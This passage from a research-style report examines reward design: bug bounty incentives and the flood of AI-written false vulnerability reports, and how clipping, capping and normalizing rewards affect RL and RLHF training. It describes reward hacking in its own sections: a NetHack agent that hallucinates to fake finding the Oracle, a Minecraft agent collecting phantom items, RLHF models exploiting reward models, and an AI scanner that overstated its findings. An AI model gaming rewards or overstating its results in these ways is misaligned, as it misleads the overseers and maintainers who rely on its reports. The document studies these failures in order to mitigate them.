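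*CompassPlay* suppressed the copying by multiplying the cosine by 1 minus the share of tokens the two statements have in common, so an exact copy earns nothing. With this correction, the method solved as many theorems as the difficulty reward did in 150 iterations and used 40% less processor time, although each result comes from a single run. Because the correction counts shared tokens, more thorough renaming could still make an old theorem look new.

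### Searching for likely accidents

Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulators use a reward that favours likely failures instead. In adaptive stress testing, an agent controls the car's surroundings, such as the movements of pedestrians and the errors in the car's sensors, and tries to cause a crash. If rarer crashes got a higher reward, the agent could always invent a stranger one, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the side of a parked car. The reward therefore adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the agent's actions, and subtracts a large penalty if the run ends without a crash. A crash that needs three events, each with a 1 in 10 chance, scores −6.9, while one that needs a single 1 in 10,000 event scores −9.2. The first scores higher because it is ten times as likely. Without a large penalty, the agent would score highest by leaving the traffic normal and causing no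 crash. The most likely crash may still be one that no driver could have avoided, and once the agent has found it, this reward doesn't reward the agent for finding a different kind.

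## How do people and their AI tools respond to bug bounties?

Software companies paid people to find bugs long before anyone trained a model to do it. A bug bounty program pays outsiders who find a security flaw and report it privately, so that the owner can fix it before someone exploits it. The payment rises steeply with the flaw's severity.

### How a program works

Google runs one of the largest programs. As Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, describe it, a report goes through four steps:

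1. A participant, whom the industry calls a researcher, submits a description of the flaw.
2. Google's security engineers judge whether the flaw is real, how severe it is and how good the report is. Most reports turn out to contain no flaw in a product.
3. The engineers send real flaws to the teams that own the products, and merge reports of the same underlying problem.
4. Reviewers set the payment. A published table gives the maximum for each type of flaw and each tier of product, and the reviewers add bonuses or deductions.

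In May 2024, the rewards in that table ranged from $100 for a minor flaw in a low-priority application to $31,337 for a flaw that let an attacker run code on Google's servers.

A second report of the same flaw typically earns nothing. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, paid only the first person to report each flaw, and only after the project's maintainers had fixed it and made it public. According to HackerOne (2026), the company that runs the fund, 80% of each reward went to the finder and 20% to the project.

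Paying only the first finder stops people from collecting repeatedly for one flaw. It also encourages haste, because a researcher who spends another week checking whether a flaw is serious may lose the whole payment to someone who didn't check. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes an alternative that starts with a low reward and raises it steadily until someone reports a bug. Researchers can then earn more by keeping a bug secret until a rival seems likely to find it.

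### Bug hunting as a lottery

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programs on HackerOne's platform, using rewards paid up to February 2016. They compare bug hunting to the St. Petersburg lottery, a game that the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713. The pot starts at 2 and doubles each time a coin lands heads. The first tail ends the game, and the player wins the pot. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays 2ⁿ, so every possible length adds 1 to the average prize:

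average prize = 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit. Yet half of all games pay only 2, and only one in 512 pays 1,024 or more, so few people want to stake much on a game.

In Maillart and colleagues' model, the chance of finding each further bug is a fixed fraction β of the chance of finding the previous one, and the reward is Λ times as large. If Λ is above 1, the chance of earning at least x falls as 1/x^μ, where μ = |log β| / log Λ. When β is 1/2 and Λ is 2, μ is 1 and the model is the St. Petersburg lottery, which has the same heavy tail as a 1/p reward.

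Real programs were less generous. The total reward for finding k bugs in one program grew as k^1.40, but the chance of finding that many fell as k^−1.85, so the expected payoff, which is the product of the two, shrank as k^−0.45. For a researcher who worked across all the programs, the exponents were 1.24 and −1.05, and the expected payoff grew slowly, as k^0.19. The table shows the values these curves give, with everything set to 1 for the first bug.

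| Bugs found | Chance, one program | Total reward, one program | Expected payoff, one program | Expected payoff, all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 9.5 | 0.49 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 25 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 66 | 0.26 | 1.77 |

Researchers therefore do better by moving to a new program than by continuing to search an old one, and they appear to do so. Discoveries fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since a program's launch, so after 16 weeks a program received about a third as many per week as in its first week. In the simplest statistical model, each new program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. The evidence that researchers followed higher bounties is weaker, because the size of the new programs' rewards had a detectable effect in only one of three versions of the model.

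The payoff figures leave out the time researchers spend searching, which Maillart and colleagues could not measure. The figures also combine people of very different skill, so they don't show the odds any one researcher faces.

### What a larger top reward achieved

In July 2024 Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the rewards for its lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after. They merged duplicates and counted only confirmed vulnerabilities. The table gives the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment.

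| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier (products where a flaw has global impact) | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| All bugs | About 37 | About 50 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |

The tenfold rise in the top tier is based on only 6 bugs in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Even at the lower end of that interval, the number of top-tier bugs rose more than twice as fast as the payment in percentage terms. Across all tiers, doubling the average payment would bring in only about 21% more bugs.

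The top-tier bugs were also cheaper than you might expect from the headline figure, at about $17,600 for each additional bug. Their average payment rose from $7,417 to $16,626, and Google's monthly spending on them rose from about $2,500 to $55,000.

Two other Google programs, whose published rewards had not changed, showed no significant increase, which makes a general upward trend less likely. But Google also launched a separate program for its Cloud products in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues left out Cloud bugs, top-tier bugs still increased, but the total did not. The description of the top column in the rewards table also changed in July, so some of the increase could come from reviewers classifying similar bugs differently.

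Reviewers rated severity separately from tier, and bugs of high or critical severity had an elasticity of only 0.26. So there is stronger evidence that the money drew researchers to Google's most important products than that it produced more dangerous attacks. Experienced researchers found more top-tier bugs than before. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but they included a small group of productive researchers.

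The study covers only confirmed bugs, so it can't show how many false or exaggerated reports the larger prize attracted. Its main data also end in 2024, before AI tools for finding bugs were widely available.

### False reports at curl

The best record of false reports comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began offering a bounty, financed by the Internet Bug Bounty. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000, or about $1,150 per vulnerability.

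For years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed reports written with AI tools, and suspected that AI had also misled the people who wrote many of the others. One fabricated report, which he examines in his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), described a crash supposedly caused by a function that did not exist. The crash never happened, and the report included invented debugger output.

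Other reporters exaggerated real findings. Stenberg complained about people who twisted whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and argued for it at length, but made no effort to help fix it. Where payment rises with severity, a reporter who overstates a flaw loses nothing if the reviewers correct the rating and gains if they don't. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. His team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions from recent years as below high severity.

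The project stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026. Stenberg said this was an attempt to "remove the incentives for submitting made up lies". The fabricated flaws hurt the reviewers, who spent time and energy refuting them. Stenberg did not complain of having paid for any.

The bounty can't be the whole explanation, though. Over the same year, the number of reports stayed flat or fell slightly at Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid bounties, according to figures HackerOne gave Stenberg. He suspected that money was a large part of the cause but could not say why curl suffered more than the others.

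### After the money stopped

At first the change seemed to work. In late February, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a code-hosting site, and he thought this might explain part of the drop. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty, and the reports came back.

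| Period | Bounty | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | 3–4 a week in the months to September | Below 5% |
| March–April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| One week in October 2026 | No | About 10 a day | Not stated |

In spring 2026, the curl team was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, and the share confirmed as real vulnerabilities was at least three times as high, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The team was therefore receiving at least six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities. In October, one new version of curl came with 24 published vulnerabilities, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*.

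Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports have been "practically gone" since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI to some extent. He had earlier wondered whether such a small share of reports was confirmed in 2025 because researchers had already found the easy bugs. The record numbers since then show that many bugs remained for better tools to find.

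AI tools improved around the time the bounty ended, so ending it may not be why the quality of reports improved. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, including at Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, runs a bounty program. Still, curl's experience shows that people will report large numbers of real vulnerabilities without being paid. Credit for a published vulnerability can help a career, and Maillart and colleagues count reputation among the main motives.

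curl's experience doesn't show that unpaid researchers will look as hard for the worst flaws. By mid-2026, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023, so there were too few to reveal any effect. Google's top-tier bugs are a closer comparison, and reports of those did respond to money.

Better reports also made more work for the maintainers, because a real flaw takes longer to deal with than an obvious fake. By October they were overloaded, so from 26 October they asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work.

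### Other programs close or change

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. According to HackerOne, AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The fund's problem was too many real findings, since fabricated reports could hardly earn anything when it paid only for flaws that maintainers had already confirmed and fixed. The pause also ended payments at Node.js, which runs the JavaScript language outside web browsers. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that Node.js had no bounty budget of its own. The project still accepts reports.

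GitHub kept its bug bounty program but split it in two. In *Next chapter*, Cassell (2026) announced new rewards for reports made from 27 July and said that the company wanted to stay open to all researchers but needed "a baseline that keeps the program workable for everyone". The public program now pays less, while an invitation-only program pays about three to four times as much per report, according to TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

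Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software on 1 October. It explained that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Wang and colleagues had used this program for comparison, among others, because its rewards had stayed about the same since 2022, so there is no sign that a recent increase in rewards caused the rise in submissions.

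Google's account seems to conflict with Stenberg's, since he says false reports had nearly disappeared months earlier. One possible reason is that Google was still paying and curl was not. Another is that the two count different things. Many of the reports curl receives describe a real bug that poses no security risk, and a reviewer who accepts only vulnerabilities could call those invalid.

### Who bears the cost of a false report

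A sponsor pays no bounty when a report fails, but someone still has to read it. At curl, a team of seven experienced maintainers did this. Assessing one report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of them, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). About 5% of reports were confirmed, so the team assessed about 20 for each vulnerability it found.

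If a confirmed report earned $1,150 on average, a report with a 5% chance of success was worth about $57 to the person submitting it. That is poor pay for two days of careful work but good pay for ten minutes with a chatbot. Even a report with a 1% chance was worth $11.50, so someone who sent a hundred of them could expect to earn about $1,150 without knowing which one was right.

In his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

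A large number of false reports also makes accepted reports less trustworthy. Reviewers occasionally accept a false report by mistake, and these mistakes make up a larger share of acceptances when a smaller share of submissions describe real flaws.

### Which remedies work?

Requiring a working proof deals with fabrication, because a reviewer can run the proof instead of arguing about whether a crash happened. GitHub asks researchers for a proof of concept, meaning code or steps that demonstrate the flaw, and tells them in *Raising the bar* that one well-researched finding is worth more than ten speculative ones. However, a proof no longer shows that the reporter put in much work. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, and Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two".

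Proof that a program misbehaves also doesn't show that an attacker could benefit. In November 2026 a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with code to reproduce them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The service found real bugs in 41 of 45 cases but greatly overstated how many mattered for security. No bounty was at stake, so exaggeration can occur without a financial incentive. Similarly, models trained on buggy programs learned to see bugs in correct ones.

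A deposit would make the author share the cost. Suppose a reporter pays d with each report and gets it back only if the report is valid. If the report has a chance q of earning a bounty B and costs almost nothing to write, sending it is unprofitable when

d > q × B / (1 − q)

With curl's average payment of $1,150, a deposit of $12 would deter reports with a 1% chance of success, and one of $61 would deter those with a 5% chance. A researcher who is 90% sure would risk little. But the deposit has to grow with the prize. Deterring someone with a 1% chance at Google's top reward of $101,010 would take a deposit of about $1,020, which many honest researchers could not afford. The sponsor would also have to refund people whose real bug turned out to be a duplicate, or they would lose the deposit as well as the reward under the first-finder rule.

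None of the programs described here has tested a deposit. Stenberg considered a simple entry fee when he closed the bounty, but decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would keep out some people with real findings. He said he might still charge one later, though with no bounty, the people paying it would be volunteers.

Reputation can work like a deposit, because a researcher with a good record has something to lose. Node.js received more than 30 reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, and then began requiring a minimum HackerOne score, which measures the quality of a researcher's past reports. At first, newcomers could still send a limited number of reports. According to a 19 February update in Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), people without a score can no longer report through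 HackerOne and must contact the security team through a chat group. Without such a rule, someone who had ruined one account's score could open another and keep reporting.

The rule excludes many poor reports, since Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of new researchers never find a bug. But it also excludes the few productive newcomers, who contributed much of the increase at Google. Maillart and colleagues argue that a program needs a steady supply of new people, because each researcher brings different skills and soon stops finding bugs in any one program. In their data, doubling the number of researchers was associated with slightly more than twice as many bugs.

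Invitation-only programs have the same drawback. GitHub reduces it by keeping a public program, where newcomers can presumably build a record, and reserving the largest rewards for people it already trusts. Strangers then have less to gain from false reports, and proven researchers still have a reason to look for severe flaws.

Lower payments make most sense for minor bugs. GitHub has replaced cash with branded merchandise for some low-risk findings, according to daily.dev's *Raising the bar*. The weak overall response to Google's higher rewards suggests that a program would lose few reports by paying less for minor bugs. However, Wang and colleagues measured an increase in rewards, and a cut might not have the opposite effect. Cutting the largest rewards looks riskier because researchers responded most to those.

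People who run AI tools can also check the results before sending them. Engineers at the security company Aisle did this with curl, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in the project. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg praises the team's skill and the accuracy of its findings. The team also contributed several dozen changes to the code. Even when false reports were at their worst, some people were sending good AI-assisted ones. According to an article from the time of the bounty's closure, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

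*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a larger pilot of a similar approach. GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, and the maintainers never had to read the rest. Such filtering works when the sender cares about the project or its own reputation, but a bounty hunter who is paid per success has no reason to do it unless rejected reports carry a penalty.

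Sponsors could also pay for repairs instead of discoveries. Google now directs some researchers to a program that rewards security improvements to its open-source projects. But maintainers still have to review each repair, and AI has made repairs easy to produce too. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time after a steep rise in AI-assisted submissions of uneven quality, as Stenberg reports in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

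## What do clipping and capping fix, and what do they cost?

GitHub now pays less for reports from people it doesn't know. Developers of AI systems often respond to false claims in a similar way, by limiting the reward. There are three kinds of limit:

- A limit on one payment replaces any reward above a ceiling with the ceiling itself. DIVER's clipped diversity bonus and CUDA-L1's clipped speed-ups work this way.
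- A limit on the total for one kind of outcome stops paying once the agent has collected enough of it. CIDEr-D, for example, counts a repeated phrase only as often as it occurs in the human caption.
- A smooth curve rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. If a prize of x pays 1,000x/(x + 1,000), a prize of 1,000 pays 500 and a prize of 10,000 pays 909. A larger prize still pays more, but never as much as 1,000.

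### The false-claim example with a limit

In the earlier example, a real event occurs once in 10,000 attempts and earns 10,000, and the verifier falsely reports an event once in 1,000 attempts. Suppose the agent could instead do ordinary work that earns 2 per attempt. The table shows the average reward per attempt before and after the designer limits each reward to 1,000.

| Activity | No limit | Limit of 1,000 |
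|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 2 | 2 |
| Chasing the event: real finds | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chasing the event: false claims | 10 | 1 |
| Chasing the event: total | 11 | 1.1 |
| Setting off the verifier at will | 10,000 | 1,000 |

With the limit, chasing the event is no longer worthwhile. But the limit reduces the rewards for real finds and false claims by the same factor, so honest search earns a tenth of what it did, and false claims still bring in ten times as much as real finds. If the agent finds a way to double the false-alarm rate, chasing the event earns 2.1 per attempt and becomes worthwhile again.

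If an agent can trigger the verifier at will, it still earns a reward of 1,000 each time, 500 times the reward for ordinary work. Only a cap of 2 or less would remove that incentive, but a rare find would then earn no more than ordinary work.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task in the dungeon game *NetHack* was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. It succeeded in 40% of games without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing shape at random. Often one of them eventually looked like the Oracle, and the environment recorded a success. Capping the reward would have reduced it equally for real and false successes.

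Limiting the total reward for all reports of the rare event works better against an agent like this. If the limit is 1,000, an agent that fakes the event once and then does ordinary work for the rest of 10,000 attempts earns 20,998, only about 5% of it from the fake. But the limit can also penalize honest search, because the first report the verifier accepts is a false alarm ten times out of eleven, and a real event after that earns nothing.

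Capping each reward works best when false claims are larger than real results. In the earlier example, where a timing error gave one of ten programs a false speed-up of 100, a cap of 3 cuts the error's share of the total from about 90% to 22%.

A ceiling also makes the KL penalty more effective, since the penalty fails when a few enormous rewards can raise the average. Suppose again that the original model exceeds a reward of x with probability 1/x². If no reward can exceed 1,000, a policy that uses top-scoring outputs to raise its average reward by 10 must produce them once in 100 attempts. Its KL divergence from the original model is then about 0.08, compared with 0.01 when the same gain comes from rewards of 10,000.

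### Clipped scores in Atari games

The best-known case of clipping is DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* in 2015. Reward sizes vary widely between games, so they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This changes nothing in *Pong*, where no reward is larger than 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but the agent received 1, the same as for eating a pellet.

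An agent trained this way maximizes how often it scores, not how many points it scores, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. They proposed a method called Pop-Art, which rescales the numbers the network learns to predict and leaves the rewards alone:

1. The method keeps running estimates of the average (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the values the network should predict.
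2. The network learns to predict (value − μ)/σ, which stays in a moderate range whatever the game.
3. When μ or σ changes, the method adjusts the network's last layer so that its actual predictions stay the same. If μ is 20 and σ is 10, an output of 3 stands for a value of 50. If μ rises to 30 and σ to 20, the adjusted layer gives 1 for the same input.

The largest possible normalized value is √((1 − β)/β), where β is the weight of the newest value in the running estimates. When β is 0.0001, this maximum is about 100.

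Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art on rare events. They trained a small network to convert binary numbers below 1,024 into ordinary ones, but every 1,000th example had the answer 65,535. Ordinary training needed very small steps to stay stable when that example appeared, so it barely improved between appearances. Pop-Art could use steps ten times as large, and its errors were much smaller.

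They then compared clipping with Pop-Art on 57 Atari games, using a later version of DQN. The table gives the game scores for six of them.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| *Centipede* | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| *Gopher* | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| *Time Pilot* | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
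| *Star Gunner* | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| *Video Pinball* | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts. In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent went straight for the mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. One reason the real scores led to worse play here, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, is that both agents discounted the future so heavily that they planned only about a dozen seconds ahead.

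Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. Both scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to find a reward before its size can matter.

Pop-Art makes large rewards easier to learn from but doesn't reduce the incentive to make false claims. The agent still maximizes the original rewards, so a false claim that earns a reward of 10,000 is worth 5,000 times as much as ordinary work that earns 2.

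Clipping is still used in recent work such as *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), which trains Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 or 1 but reports the games' real scores. In *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives. The paper attributes this to the design of many Atari games, which happens to suit counting rewards regardless of their size, so the result doesn't imply that clipping would do as well on other tasks. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that an agent trained on clipped rewards can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, even when they come from very different situations.

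Clipping and rescaling can also work together. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent to play all 57 games. With Pop-Art rescaling, its median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without Pop-Art, it was about 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped rewards.

According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the dominant method for agents that train on real scores was by then a smooth curve that compresses large values. It had performed significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari, and Agent57, then the strongest Atari agent, used it. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested Pop-Art on the simple game *Catch*. An ordinary agent scored 0.993 with normal rewards, but only 0.002 when every reward was 1,000 times as large.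 With Pop-Art, it scored 0.996 on the enlarged rewards. When the rewards were a thousandth of their normal size, both versions played at about chance level.

### Bounded rewards in training from human feedback

Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train a model against a reward model. Very high scores often come from answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways to limit such scores. They recommend a reward that has an upper limit, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their own version is

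reward = sigmoid(answer's score − score of a reference answer)

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the reference answer comes from the model before this training. Raising an answer's lead over the reference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward. Raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004.

The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, a method that uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model to the starting model, after adjusting for response length.

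| Reward used in training | Preferred to the starting model | Average length compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Score rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Sigmoid of the lead over reference answers | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

In one severe failure, a model trained on raw scores was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with that of a Las Vegas trip. It praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but gave no prices.

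Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rose with the running average as the policy learned to get higher scores. Fu and colleagues substantially reduced reward hacking by using a fixed ceiling instead. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum also became less effective when they trained for twice as long, while the sigmoid remained effective.

The sigmoid did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit was keeping quality high for longer, which makes the exact stopping point less important. It also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic for large rewards to destabilize. Under GRPO, the share of a Llama model's answers that the judge preferred fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and to about 62% with the sigmoid. A Qwen model did slightly better without the sigmoid, at 84% compared with 81%.

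### Limits on quantity

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in *Minecraft*, which takes a long chain of simpler items. The agent earned a reward for each item in the chain, but only up to roughly the number of that item a person would need. The table shows some of these rewards.

| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Maximum total |
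|---|---|---|---|
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | No limit |

Dividing the reward by the number of items keeps bulk goods from dominating the total. If every item had earned a reward of 1, the agent could have earned 20 from planks and only 1 from the crafting table it needed next. The researchers set no limit on diamonds and diamond pickaxes because they wanted the agent to keep making them. The agent can earn 24 in total from the 13 limited items and 16 from each diamond pickaxe and its three diamonds, so an agent that can make several pickaxes has good reason to continue.

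The limits didn't stop the agent from collecting rewards for items it hadn't made. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being made. The player can't use it, but the reward function counted it. One version of the agent learned to exploit this and never learned to make even the tools that come before a pickaxe.

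The quantity limit kept a phantom crafting table from earning more than 1, but the phantom could use up the limit and leave no direct reward for a real table. Only the real table led to later rewards. A version trained further on the opening minutes of human games already tended to make real tables, and it didn't get stuck making phantom ones. According to Dharna and colleagues, a model that often reaches the later items will give up the trick even if it rediscovers it, because phantom items lower its overall score.

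### How normalization can undo a limit

A small reward can still have a large effect if the training method rescales it afterwards. Suppose all eight answers in a GRPO group fail, but one earns a bonus of 0.01 for something else. The group's average reward is 0.00125 and its standard deviation is about 0.0033, so that answer's advantage is

(0.01 − 0.00125)/0.0033 = 2.65

A lone real success that earns 1 gets the same advantage. Cutting the bonus to 0.001 changes nothing, because the average and the standard deviation shrink with it. (Software that calculates the standard deviation by dividing by 7 instead of 8 gives 2.47 in every case.)

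The same thing happens when all the answers succeed. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) analyses a bonus clipped so that an answer that disagrees with the majority can never score above one that agrees. When all the answers agree, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and the division scales it up to full strength.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Wang trained Qwen models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where success earned 10 and failure earned 0. At each step, the model also predicted what it would observe next and earned a bonus of 0.1 times the improvement in its accuracy since the previous step. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt, or 1% of the reward for success.

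Even so, every model trained with this bonus and ordinary GRPO collapsed. Early in training, all the attempts in a group often failed, so most of the difference in their rewards came from the bonus. The model learned to stay where it could predict everything. By the end, its predictions were perfect, every attempt ran to the 50-step limit, and it almost never completed a task. Wang calls this getting stuck in a dark room, in contrast to agents rewarded for prediction errors, which get stuck in front of a noisy television.

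The table shows the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model at the end of training. Most of the figures come from a single run.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% |
| Bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus one-tenth the size | 1.0% |
| Bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Bonus, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
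| Bonus normalized separately, then limited | 31.2% |
| Random bonus that the model can't influence | 23.4% |

Making the bonus ten times smaller didn't help, but removing the division did. Even the random bonus, which the model couldn't exploit, was harmful because the division turned meaningless differences into large updates. Once a model had collapsed, nothing Wang tried restored it, including removing the division. Models trained without the division did equally well with and without the bonus.

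A filter that discards groups with identical rewards wouldn't catch this problem, because the bonus makes the rewards differ. The filter would have to check only success at the task.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a test with graded rewards in which training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. Another option is to add the bonus after the division, as ExTra does.

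Clipping the advantage itself, as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) does, only partly fixes the problem. If the limit is 1, the answer with the 0.01 bonus and the lone real success both get an advantage of 1. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) also limits the advantage regardless of the size of the reward. In a group of eight, the limit is about 1.53 before the method further weights individual words.

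*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) does preserve the difference in size by setting a minimum for the divisor when most attempts already succeed and the remaining differences are in efficiency. If that minimum were 0.3 in the example above, the 0.01 bonus would get an advantage of only 0.03, while a lone success would still get 2.65.

### Where to set the limit

The false-claim example gives an upper bound for the limit. If ordinary work pays w per attempt, chasing the rare event stops paying when the limit is below

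w/(p + f)

where p is the event's frequency and f is the false-alarm rate. Here that is 2/0.0011, or about 1,818. But honest search pays as well as ordinary work only if a real find earns at least w/p, which is 20,000. The first figure is lower than the second for any verifier that makes mistakes, so no limit can make an agent search for real finds without also rewarding it for false ones. A better verifier narrows the gap. With one false alarm in 90,000 attempts, the upper bound rises to 18,000.

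If designers know roughly how large a real result can be, they can set the limit just above it, as Liu and colleagues did when they capped speed-ups at 3. If they don't, they can check high-scoring outputs with an independent measure and look for the point where a higher reward no longer means better quality. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, this happened when the sigmoid reward passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 over the reference answer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a related result by Khalaf and colleagues. When an imperfect reward is used to choose among a model's outputs, true quality first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the turning point.

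A limit based on the distribution of past rewards is less suitable for rare events. Van Hasselt and colleagues discuss scaling values so that a fixed share of them, such as 99%, falls between −1 and 1, which protects training from outliers. But a designer who also clipped values outside that range would reduce every reward for a one-in-10,000 event to the level of a one-in-100 event.

### Splitting one find into several

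A cap on each reward encourages an agent to divide one large find into several smaller ones. With a cap of 1,000, a find worth 10,000 earns only 1,000, but an agent that can present it as ten finds worth 1,000 each earns the full 10,000. Clipped Atari rewards create the same incentive, since a ghost worth 1,600 points earns a reward of 1 and two pellets earn 2.

A smooth curve lets an agent earn more by splitting a find of any size. With the formula 1,000x/(x + 1,000), a find of 10,000 earns 909 as a whole, 5,000 when split into ten equal parts and 9,091 when split into a hundred. The same is true of any curve that starts at zero and gets steadily flatter.

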